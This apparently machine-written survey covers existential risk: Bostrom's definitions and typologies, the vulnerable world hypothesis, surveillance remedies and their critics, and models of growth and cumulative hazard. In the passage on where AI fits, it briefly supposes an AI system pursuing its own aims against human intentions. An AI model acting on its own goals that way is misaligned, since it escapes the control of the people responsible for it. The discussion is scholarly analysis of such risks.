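# Long-term foresight and existential risk from transformative science and technology

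## Basic ideas: existential risk, technology and humanity's possible futures

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. People who study such risks pay close attention to technology because it has driven most of the lasting change in the human condition. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) uses the word "technology" broadly, to include language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors and machine guns. In this sense, technology accounts for most of the differences between modern and hunter-gatherer life, including longer lifespans and larger populations. By his figures, about 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, around 200 million in the year 1, and over 6.6 billion when he wrote. For most of that time, change was too slow for anyone to notice, and people who imagined the future pictured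 a world materially like their own.

The same build-up of knowledge eventually gave people the means to destroy civilization. In 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that one nuclear bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port. Six years later, single bombs destroyed Hiroshima and then Nagasaki. Within a few more years, the arsenals were large enough to end civilization as we know it, as Beard and Bronson recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023). Partly for this kind of reason, Bostrom prefers the term technological "development" to "progress". Greater capability has often made life better, but it does not do so by definition.

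### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure. Genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed annihilation to "premature extinction" and specified that the potential at stake was potential "for desirable future development".

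Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition needs the word "premature". Humanity will end some day, if only in the heat death of the universe, and if it lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The word "desirable" makes the concept partly evaluative, as Bostrom acknowledges, and philosophers dispute how far the definition relies on hidden value judgments. Both of Bostrom's wordings refer to intelligent life that began on Earth rather than to *Homo sapiens*, so our descendants' gradual evolution into another species would not in itself be a catastrophe.

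Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk, covering any risk of serious global harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, trace the most widely cited definition to a 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, and add that it may also be the vaguest. Suppose, for example, that a virus kills everyone it infects and 95 percent of the world's population dies, but a few groups quarantine themselves in time. This would be an unprecedented global catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild. If the virus reached those groups as well, the catastrophe would be existential.

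A catastrophe can be existential without killing anyone, though. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade among the horrors from which humanity could eventually recover. A worldwide and irreversible regime of that kind would meet the definition, because people would survive but lose most of their possible future. Bostrom uses the term "permanent stagnation" for every future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. His example of how this might happen is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, but the category also includes a collapse from which humanity never rebuilds.

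He adds two classes for civilizations that do reach maturity. In a "flawed realization", they use their powers hopelessly badly. One of his examples is a rich future in which machines without conscious experience have replaced people, so no one is there to enjoy the wealth. In "subsequent ruination", a good start later goes permanently wrong.

### Four families of futures, and a fuller map

Bostrom's 2009 essay sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction is the easiest to explain, because an estimated 99.9 percent of all species that ever lived are already extinct.

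Recurrent collapse means that civilization falls, recovers and falls again without end. Every collapse so far has been local, and other societies have carried on. An endless global cycle would need a rather unusual cause, one that brought down every advanced civilization, whatever it had learned from the ruins of the last, but never wiped out all the survivors.

In a plateau scenario, technological capability levels off permanently, either near today's level or somewhat above it. Bostrom considers what could cause this and finds each explanation unconvincing. The laws of physics do not seem to rule out further progress. Difficulty would only delay it, unless the remaining problems could not be broken into manageable steps, and even then they would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike. Humanity might decide to stop, but every country and underground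 movement would have to comply for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to ensure this might itself transform the human condition.

He calls such a transformation "posthumanity", meaning a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition, whether or not human bodies change. Copying human minds onto computers would qualify, for example, because the copies could multiply in hours and would never have to age. The change might come gradually or, as the "singularity" hypothesis holds, in one short burst.

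The likelihood of each of the four families depends on how far ahead we look. Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened by a given date can only rise as the date gets later, and the same is true of the chance that humanity has reached posthumanity at least once. If each round of a cycle of collapses carries some chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity, and that chance does not shrink towards zero fast enough, the cycle is certain to end eventually. The same reasoning applies to a plateau, although Bostrom thinks it could last longer, since a very stable political system with far better surveillance might prevent change. The argument is persuasive about the very long run but is of little use for predicting the next thousand years, because a plateau could easily last that long.

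A decade later, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) classified humanity's possible futures in more detail in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They distinguish status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories. In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays recognizable to a present-day observer. They doubt that this can last, since the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years even if nothing else intervenes. They also concede that people are badly placed to judge how durable their own civilization is.

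In their catastrophe trajectories, survivors might lose industry but keep farming, or lose both. In either case, they might die out, stay where they are, or recover and go on to transform themselves after all. Farming has fairly good prospects, in their view, because survivors would remember that it works and would inherit libraries and crops that took thousands of years to breed. The climate complicates this, because agriculture arose only in the present warm and unusually stable period.

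Industry looks harder to recover. It developed independently only once, in Britain, after several advanced agricultural civilizations had failed to develop it, and survivors would find the most easily extracted fossil fuels and ores already used up. But they could use hydropower and salvage steel from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues tentatively estimate a roughly even chance that industry would ever return once lost.

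This view conflicts with that of Bostrom, who in 2009 found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible. If he is right, extinction is in a different category from nearly everything milder. But if many disasters that leave survivors still have a substantial chance of being existential, as Baum and colleagues argue, then preventing extinction is not automatically more important than preventing a very large catastrophe. The evidence can't settle the disagreement, because an industrial revolution has happened only once and nobody knows how much of it was luck.

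The remaining two classes divide what Bostrom calls posthumanity. Technological transformation comes from breakthroughs such as manufacturing with atomic precision, the biological enhancement of people, or AI that surpasses them. It may end very well or in catastrophe, and Baum and colleagues include possible outcomes worse than extinction, in which experience is so bad on balance that having none would be preferable. Astronomical trajectories begin with settlements beyond Earth that can support themselves, since colonies that depend on Earth would die with it. A civilization that spreads in every direction at some maximum speed fills a sphere, so once it makes the best possible use of each unit of volume, its size can grow only with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

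### Adding up risk over time

Estimating how long civilization can last requires adding up risk over time. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) defines as the risk of existential catastrophe per period. More precisely, it is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a stretch of time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe in that stretch is 1 − e^(−H).

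If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, then over a year H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the world has survived the previous months. Over ten years at the same rate, H reaches 1.2 and the chance rises to about 70 percent. If the hazard rate stays constant, however low it is, H grows without limit. Lasting survival therefore requires the rate to fall towards zero quickly enough for H to stay finite.

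A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, whereas a transition risk, which some papers call a step risk, comes from making a particular advance. The distinction seems to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Nuclear weapons have posed both a state risk and a transition risk. Large arsenals are a state risk because the longer they stand ready, the greater the total chance of war, whether deliberate or accidental. The first atomic test, in 1945, was a transition risk because some of those involved had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because the kind of risk that guides decisions depends on what people know at the time.

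The distinction matters when deciding how fast to move. If the world is in a dangerous state, there is reason to get out of that state soon. The danger of a transition generally doesn't depend on how long it takes, so whether to hurry or wait depends on the particular case. A single invention can bring both kinds of risk, one after the other, as the atomic bomb did.

The EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk. This kind of AI is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives this definition alongside the older notion of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its ability, so a collection of systems could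 qualify if together they remade the economy, even if none was better than people at everything, while a brilliant system that nobody used would not qualify.

### How the field formed

The idea that humanity could die out, with no afterlife and no new cycle to follow, is fairly recent. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, point out that most scientists doubted any species could go extinct until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that mammoths and mastodons had. Novelists took up the theme early, including Mary Shelley in *The Last Man* (1826).

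Organized scientific concern began with people who had worked on the atomic bomb. In June 1945 members of the Manhattan Project in Chicago helped advance the Franck report, which foresaw a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The same circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue came out four months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1947 the *Bulletin* put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson write that these scientists did groundwork there for the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties of the 1960s. In the 1980s Carl Sagan and others put forward the "nuclear winter" hypothesis, which held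 that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Environmental warnings also appeared during the Cold War, from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* to *The Limits to Growth*.

Most of this work dealt with one danger at a time. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which considered all the dangers together and counted the loss of humanity's potential as well as deaths. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Other centres had opened by then, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

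Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves of research on existential risk. The first had roots in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. The second grew with effective altruism after 2009 and rested on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses on global systems more than on single hazards. This approach is appealing because tracing a disaster to one cause, as the first wave tended to do, works only when a few simple causal paths lead to it.

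In a systematic review of the field, Jehn and colleagues searched the open database OpenAlex in July 2024 for every document that mentions "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437 and sorted them into ten research communities based on how many references the documents share. Artificial intelligence was the largest subject, with climate change a close second. Other communities dealt with pandemics, governance, food security after a catastrophe, and the field's own foundations. Output grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although those counts include some papers that mention the terms only in passing.

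The method also misses relevant work that uses neither phrase, which may partly explain why nuclear war, where the subject began, forms no cluster of its own. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60 percent of the publications, and roughly three-quarters of authors are men. In the foundational and food-security clusters, a small group of people writes most of the papers.

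## Ways an invention can endanger civilization

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that some level of technology would, by default, devastate any civilization that reached it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it", and people could not put it back, because they can't un-invent things. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to wise policy.

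The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, roughly the present world order, has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Global governance is also limited, so states can't reliably solve their coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, motives vary widely. Many people and states act for money, power or convenience, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so would harm them greatly.

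Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half for over a decade. Today, 15 percent of the population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. A disaster at this threshold need not be existential. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know what could justify drastic changes in government. He expects that even people who distrust surveillance would accept far more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

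### Easy nukes

The most obvious black ball would be a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. Bostrom's thought experiment about one starts from the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933, Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that someone could instead have made one by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

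Szilard would try to keep the discovery secret. But few colleagues would agree to stop publishing unless he explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the idea. Physics would keep advancing, and before long any inventive science student could make the same discovery. In a 1955 essay discussed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that attempts to separate classified from open science succeed for perhaps five years.

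Szilard and Einstein might then persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government would have to close university physics departments without saying why, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Some would guess right, and one of them might tell a friend to show off or publish because he thought the ban was wrong. If 500 people know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of releasing it, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 percent. Even if the secret held, scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves.

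The remaining option is to control the materials. No civilization can do without metal, but a government could ban glass and seize batteries, and might have the support to try after a few cities were destroyed. Even then, broken glass would remain for a long time and some people would have hidden their batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, society continues without electricity or glass, under strict surveillance, with punishments as harsh as execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, nuclear civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors relearn how to make glass and generators.

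Nothing known in 1933 guaranteed that nuclear weapons would be hard to make. The energy in one is cheap. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices. Most people cannot build a bomb because the fissile material is hard to make.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier an attack is, the less damage each one has to do to cause the same number of expected deaths, because expected deaths equal the number of people capable of an attack, times the share who are willing, times the deaths per attack. The scenarios below are Bostrom's, but the figures are only illustrative.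 In the two "moderately easy" cases, a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to carry out one attack, so the first column counts people who could lead such a team.

| Scenario | People capable | Share willing | Attacks | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | 2 billion | 1 in a million | 2,000 | 1 million | 2 billion |
| Moderately easy nukes | 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
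| Moderately easy "bio-doom" | 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 2 billion | 2 billion or more |

With easy nukes, many attacks would together pass the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, though no single attacker could come close to it. The attackers would not need to coordinate. Moderately easy nukes would be horrifying but would leave most cities standing. In the biological case, one successful attack would pass the threshold, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance of at least one success. Even if successful attacks came at an average rate of only one in ten years, two would be expected over 20 years, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent.

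The share of people willing to cause mass destruction is the least certain number in the estimate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to the residual, because in a large enough population some people will do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. He also cites the attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda to get nuclear and biological weapons. These cases show that the share is above zero, but not how large it is.

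An invention can also make destruction more likely without making it easier, by giving people with ordinary motives a reason to cause it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned towards attacking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. The pressure to strike first eased once both sides had weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, above all on submarines. The side that struck first would have survived fairly well, or believed it would, if submarines had been easy to track, one nuclear explosion had destroyed other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could have detected a missile launch in time. Mutual fear could then have started a war that neither side wanted. Submarines may not always have been so hard to find, since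 a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet ones were.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating even without a powerful actor. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. Driving a car would be no more immoral than it is now, but the harm would add up because so many people have good reasons to drive.

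Type-0 covers accidents that would happen even in a well-coordinated world, because everyone would wrongly judge the benefits greater than the harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists' calculations suggest this is almost impossible, but a calculation can contain a hidden error, as one did before the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test. According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), scientists today would meet far more resistance than they once did if they argued that such an experiment was safe enough because the chance of disaster was provably small.

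The first atomic test is a less clear example of Type-0. Suppose calculations had left a 1 percent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Any disaster would then have come from rivalry as well as bad luck, which would make it Type-2a. The distinction matters because better coordination could prevent a disaster that comes from rivalry, but not one that everybody would have agreed to risk.

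### The remedies and their cost in liberty

A vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed, because it could leave the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would mean permanent stagnation if it worked, but that holding back particular dangerous technologies could help. Each of the other remedies changes one of the three features of the default condition.

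Changing people's motives would help most where only a few actors matter. If two nuclear powers trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming. Changing motives would achieve little against Type-1 threats, in which a technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. Halving the number of potential attackers reduces it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere across a range of three to six orders of magnitude, that reduction makes a difference in only 5 to 10 percent of cases. Removing the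 danger would require re-engineering human nature worldwide, which would be more intrusive than surveillance.

Type-2b threats are also hard to prevent by making people more altruistic. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt half the world. If greater altruism raised that threshold to 2 percent, it would help only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

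Preventive policing is the remedy aimed most directly at Type-1. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the tag's name for its Orwellian sound. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, AI programs classify what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. The officers can question the wearer, send a drone or make an arrest. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1 percent of world GDP.

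The system would clearly reduce liberty. A despotic government could use it to protect itself from rebellion, and people with unpopular opinions or unusual lives would have no anonymity. Even people with nothing to hide might become duller and more guarded. Bostrom thinks that once easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, a frightened public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

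Bostrom doubts that states would have time to build a surveillance system after a specific threat appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. A reliable system would take years to build, so states would need to have it ready beforehand, perhaps mostly switched off. Bostrom accepts that this means building "turnkey totalitarianism" and hoping that nobody uses it to impose totalitarian rule. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to agree before anyone could see the data, but he leaves open whether that would work in practice.

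Surveillance within countries does little to prevent a first strike, because the state itself is the danger. Bostrom suggests that such surveillance could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Countering Type-2a and Type-2b threats requires global governance strong enough to forbid the destructive act and inspect every country for compliance. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could do this as well as a world institution.

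A world government would end national independence and the chance to learn from rival systems. If a harmful ideology captured it, people might never be free to show that another way of living was better. Bostrom says little about such drawbacks, which he considers well known. He argues that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour the remedies, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he doesn't claim that the remedies would be good overall.

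### Does the urn make sense?

If people keep drawing from a finite urn that contains a black ball, somebody will eventually draw it. But this doesn't follow if each invention can change the balls that remain. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 percent on the next draw and halves with every draw after that. The total chance of disaster is then at most 2 percent, even over an endless future. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether invention makes the world safer quickly enough, and we can't determine that from the urn analogy.

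Bostrom partly allows for this. He admits that the metaphor has important limitations, and he describes vulnerabilities that open and then close again if protection becomes affordable. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, goes much further and argues that every dangerous invention probably has at least one antidote. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could guard against bioterrorism without making anyone wear a surveillance camera. The essay concludes that having more inventors working at once would make us safer, because they would sometimes invent a danger and its antidote together.

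Drawing several balls at once adds little safety when the urn is large. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in random order, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together in 9 cases out of 99, which raises the chance of safety only to about 55 percent. The essay also assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Bostrom thinks that destruction may keep its advantage even at technological maturity, and that there may be no protection against nuclear weapons. An antidote also has to reach people in time. Against easy nukes, the essay suggests blast-resistant buildings and living far apart, but these changes would take much longer than a week to make after the recipe got out.

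Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping which technologies depend on which others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls in the urn of possible inventions and avoid drawing them. Ćirković notes that a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part in detail, but the mechanic works on a machine that already exists, while the map would have to include technologies that don't exist yet. The map would also be useful to anyone looking for a black ball. Nielsen worries that naming a dangerous technology may almost be enough to bring it about, and he thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several founders of the leading AI companies.

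Another weakness of the urn is that it draws attention to single inventions. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) adds a fifth way for a world to be vulnerable, in which harmless inventions accumulate until the whole system is fragile. If a system needs all of its N parts and each fails independently with probability F, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With 100 parts and a 1 percent chance of failure for each, that is 63 percent. Car makers discovered such a dependency in 2011, when a tsunami in Japan closed the one factory that supplied pigment to all their suppliers of metallic paint. Companies spend too little on resilience because a company that fails can lose no more than its own value, and others bear the rest of the damage.

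This resembles Type-2b, since many people make small choices that add up to a large danger. But watching individuals wouldn't help, because nobody is doing anything the police would recognize as harmful, so Manheim recommends investing in sturdier technologies instead. His stronger claim, that collapse becomes almost certain as technology advances, holds only if failures spread or strike together and people can't go back to simpler systems. He acknowledges that modern computer networks avoid this fragility because engineers designed them to cope with faults, so fragility doesn't seem inevitable.

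### Could the remedies be the greater danger?

States have come closest to causing devastation so far. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. The essay argues that a world state would have to hold on to power to do its job, and so would have reason to crush dissent and block change. History can't settle whether states are the greater danger, because until now only states have had the means to kill on that scale, and a Type-1 invention would give others those means.

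A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* misrepresents Bostrom, who calls universal surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. The objection is fair for that passage, but Bostrom also argues that the surveillance system might have to exist before anyone knows of such a threat. The world could therefore bear much of the system's risk to guard against a civilization-destroying technology that is never invented.

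Surveillance might also drive some people to attempt attacks. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. In terms of the Type-1 sum, policing lowers the number of people who can carry out an attack, while oppression raises the share who want to. If the police stopped 90 percent of attacks but ten times as many people were willing to attempt them, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. However, Ćirković's main evidence is a work of fiction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

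Scholars of international security also worry about who would be in charge. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposes a security policy that protects humankind as a whole. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that "humanity" can't give orders, so a global security elite might pursue its own interests in humanity's name. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that makes future harm possible. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but it is hard to say when powers adopted against a risk should end. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the wider problem that the field might recommend responses that do more harm than good. Ćirković defends Bostrom on this point, arguing that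 the measures Bostrom suggests grow only in proportion to the threat.

Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes the comparison harder still. The world might recover from a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity, but a permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of devastation this century and a one in ten chance that the world could not recover from it. The existential risk is then 2 percent. A surveillance state that prevented all such disasters but had a 3 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would raise existential risk, even though it would save an enormous number of lives. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that the most drastic remedies could be a mistake even if the hypothesis is true.

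Doing nothing about global governance is also dangerous. The Cold War powers spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and, after decades of effort, agreed to only limited disarmament. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, concludes that the liberal international order has still not dealt with the threat of nuclear war. Yet countries solved ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, without a world government. Agreements on particular dangers would restrict liberty much less than a general power over every country would, although they can't protect against a danger that nobody has foreseen.

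### The evidence, and where biotechnology and AI fit

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. A single invention could show that it is true, but no number of safe inventions could refute it. Evidence for it would include the discovery of an easy way to cause mass destruction, especially if no defence followed, and signs that attack generally stays ahead of defence. Defences that worked against whole classes of weapons would be evidence against it. Better cooperation between states would make the world safer but wouldn't be evidence either way, because the hypothesis applies only to a world still in the default condition.

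Our survival so far is weak evidence that no simple process could destroy the world. Nielsen argues that nature searches at random and could have missed such a process, while people who understand physics or chemistry can aim for the rare arrangement that works. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, and fire seems impossible until someone learns enough chemistry to start one that burns across the planet. He also describes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which civilization-ending capabilities are extremely unlikely even under present conditions, and he treats this and Bostrom's view as ends of a range. Bostrom's caution seems justified, but his claim that devastation is "extremely likely" is a strong one, and the thought experiments show only that it is possible.

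Biotechnology comes closest to a Type-1 vulnerability. A pathogen can spread by itself, so one attack could do enormous damage, and at least a few groups have wanted biological weapons. The main uncertainty is how many people could make one. Cheaper DNA synthesis and better tools for amateurs raise that number. The United States requires laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to vet their staff, but Bostrom argues that no such system covers the whole world, so an attacker can look for the laxest country, and that the rules focus on samples while the danger lies increasingly in information. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so customers would not need their own machines. Defence could well work too, because a pathogen's success depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it. Biology may also hold Type-0 dangers, such as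 mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

AI fits several of the types. If it gave unskilled people expert help with weapons, more people could carry out a Type-1 attack. A race to build superintelligence would be Type-2a. Bostrom describes a leading developer who must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Companies are now competing hard to build more capable AI, so part of that description already applies. The rest depends on whether the systems could cause devastation. AI may also help locate hidden nuclear forces, which would make a safe first strike more feasible. A system that pursued its own aims is harder to classify, because Bostrom's default condition describes human motives. It might count as Type-0 if even a coordinated world would have judged it safe to build.

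AI also makes the Panopticon more feasible, since no state could hire enough people to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom writes in a footnote that rulers who kill much of their own population today usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Neither risk would deter a ruthless government that had an AI police force to put down resistance and robots to do the work. He adds that such a government would often have less reason to kill, because its power would be secure and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a good standard of living.

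## Whether faster growth raises or lowers the total risk

If some inventions could destroy civilization, slowing invention seems like an obvious precaution. But it would also reduce prosperity, because the research that produces dangerous technologies also produces vaccines and higher incomes. People would then have to choose how much danger to accept in exchange for wealth. This view goes back at least to *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, and it returned in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development.

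The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that there is usually no real trade-off between growth and safety. Aschenbrenner wrote a first draft as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and announced it in 2019 in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He and Trammell published a substantially different model in 2024 and revised it in December 2025 and January 2026. Aschenbrenner puts the argument to general readers in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

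### Less time in each dangerous state

Suppose that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Call the level of technology A and the hazard rate at that level δ(A). The hazard may rise when people learn to engineer pathogens and fall when they learn to detect new diseases early. If A grows at a constant rate g, it rises by gA per year, so the world takes dA/(gA) years to pass through a small step dA. The cumulative hazard is then

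H = ∫ δ(A) dt = (1/g) ∫ δ(A) dA/A.

The integral on the right depends only on which levels of technology the world passes through. The growth rate g appears only in the factor 1/g, so doubling it halves H.

If the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year during a stretch of development and the world takes 100 years to cross it, H is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If growth is twice as fast, the crossing takes 50 years, H is 0.1 and the chance is about 9.5 percent. When the hazard is rising, faster growth makes it rise sooner, so people alive at the time could easily conclude that growth was making them less safe, even though it lowers the total risk over the whole path.

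Under the same formula, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain if the hazard rate is above zero, because H grows without limit once g falls to zero. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the biotechnological dangers again. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

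None of this shows that growth leads to safety. If the hazard rate does not fall towards zero fast enough, catastrophe is certain at any constant growth rate, and the growth rate affects only when it happens. Faster growth could then bring it sooner. For example, if the hazard is 0.01 percent a year today and further progress would soon raise it permanently to 1 percent, civilization could expect to last about 10,000 years without further progress, but little more than 100 with it.

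A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised a related worry that the world may be at the foot of a "risk mountain", with low risk now, a very high peak ahead and safety only on the far side. If crossing the mountain means a cumulative hazard of 2, the chance of surviving it is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. Whether to cross at those odds depends on what one values, not on the mathematics alone. Someone who cares only about the chance of an unending future should still cross, because standing still forever reduces that chance to zero, but someone content with another 10,000 years should stay put.

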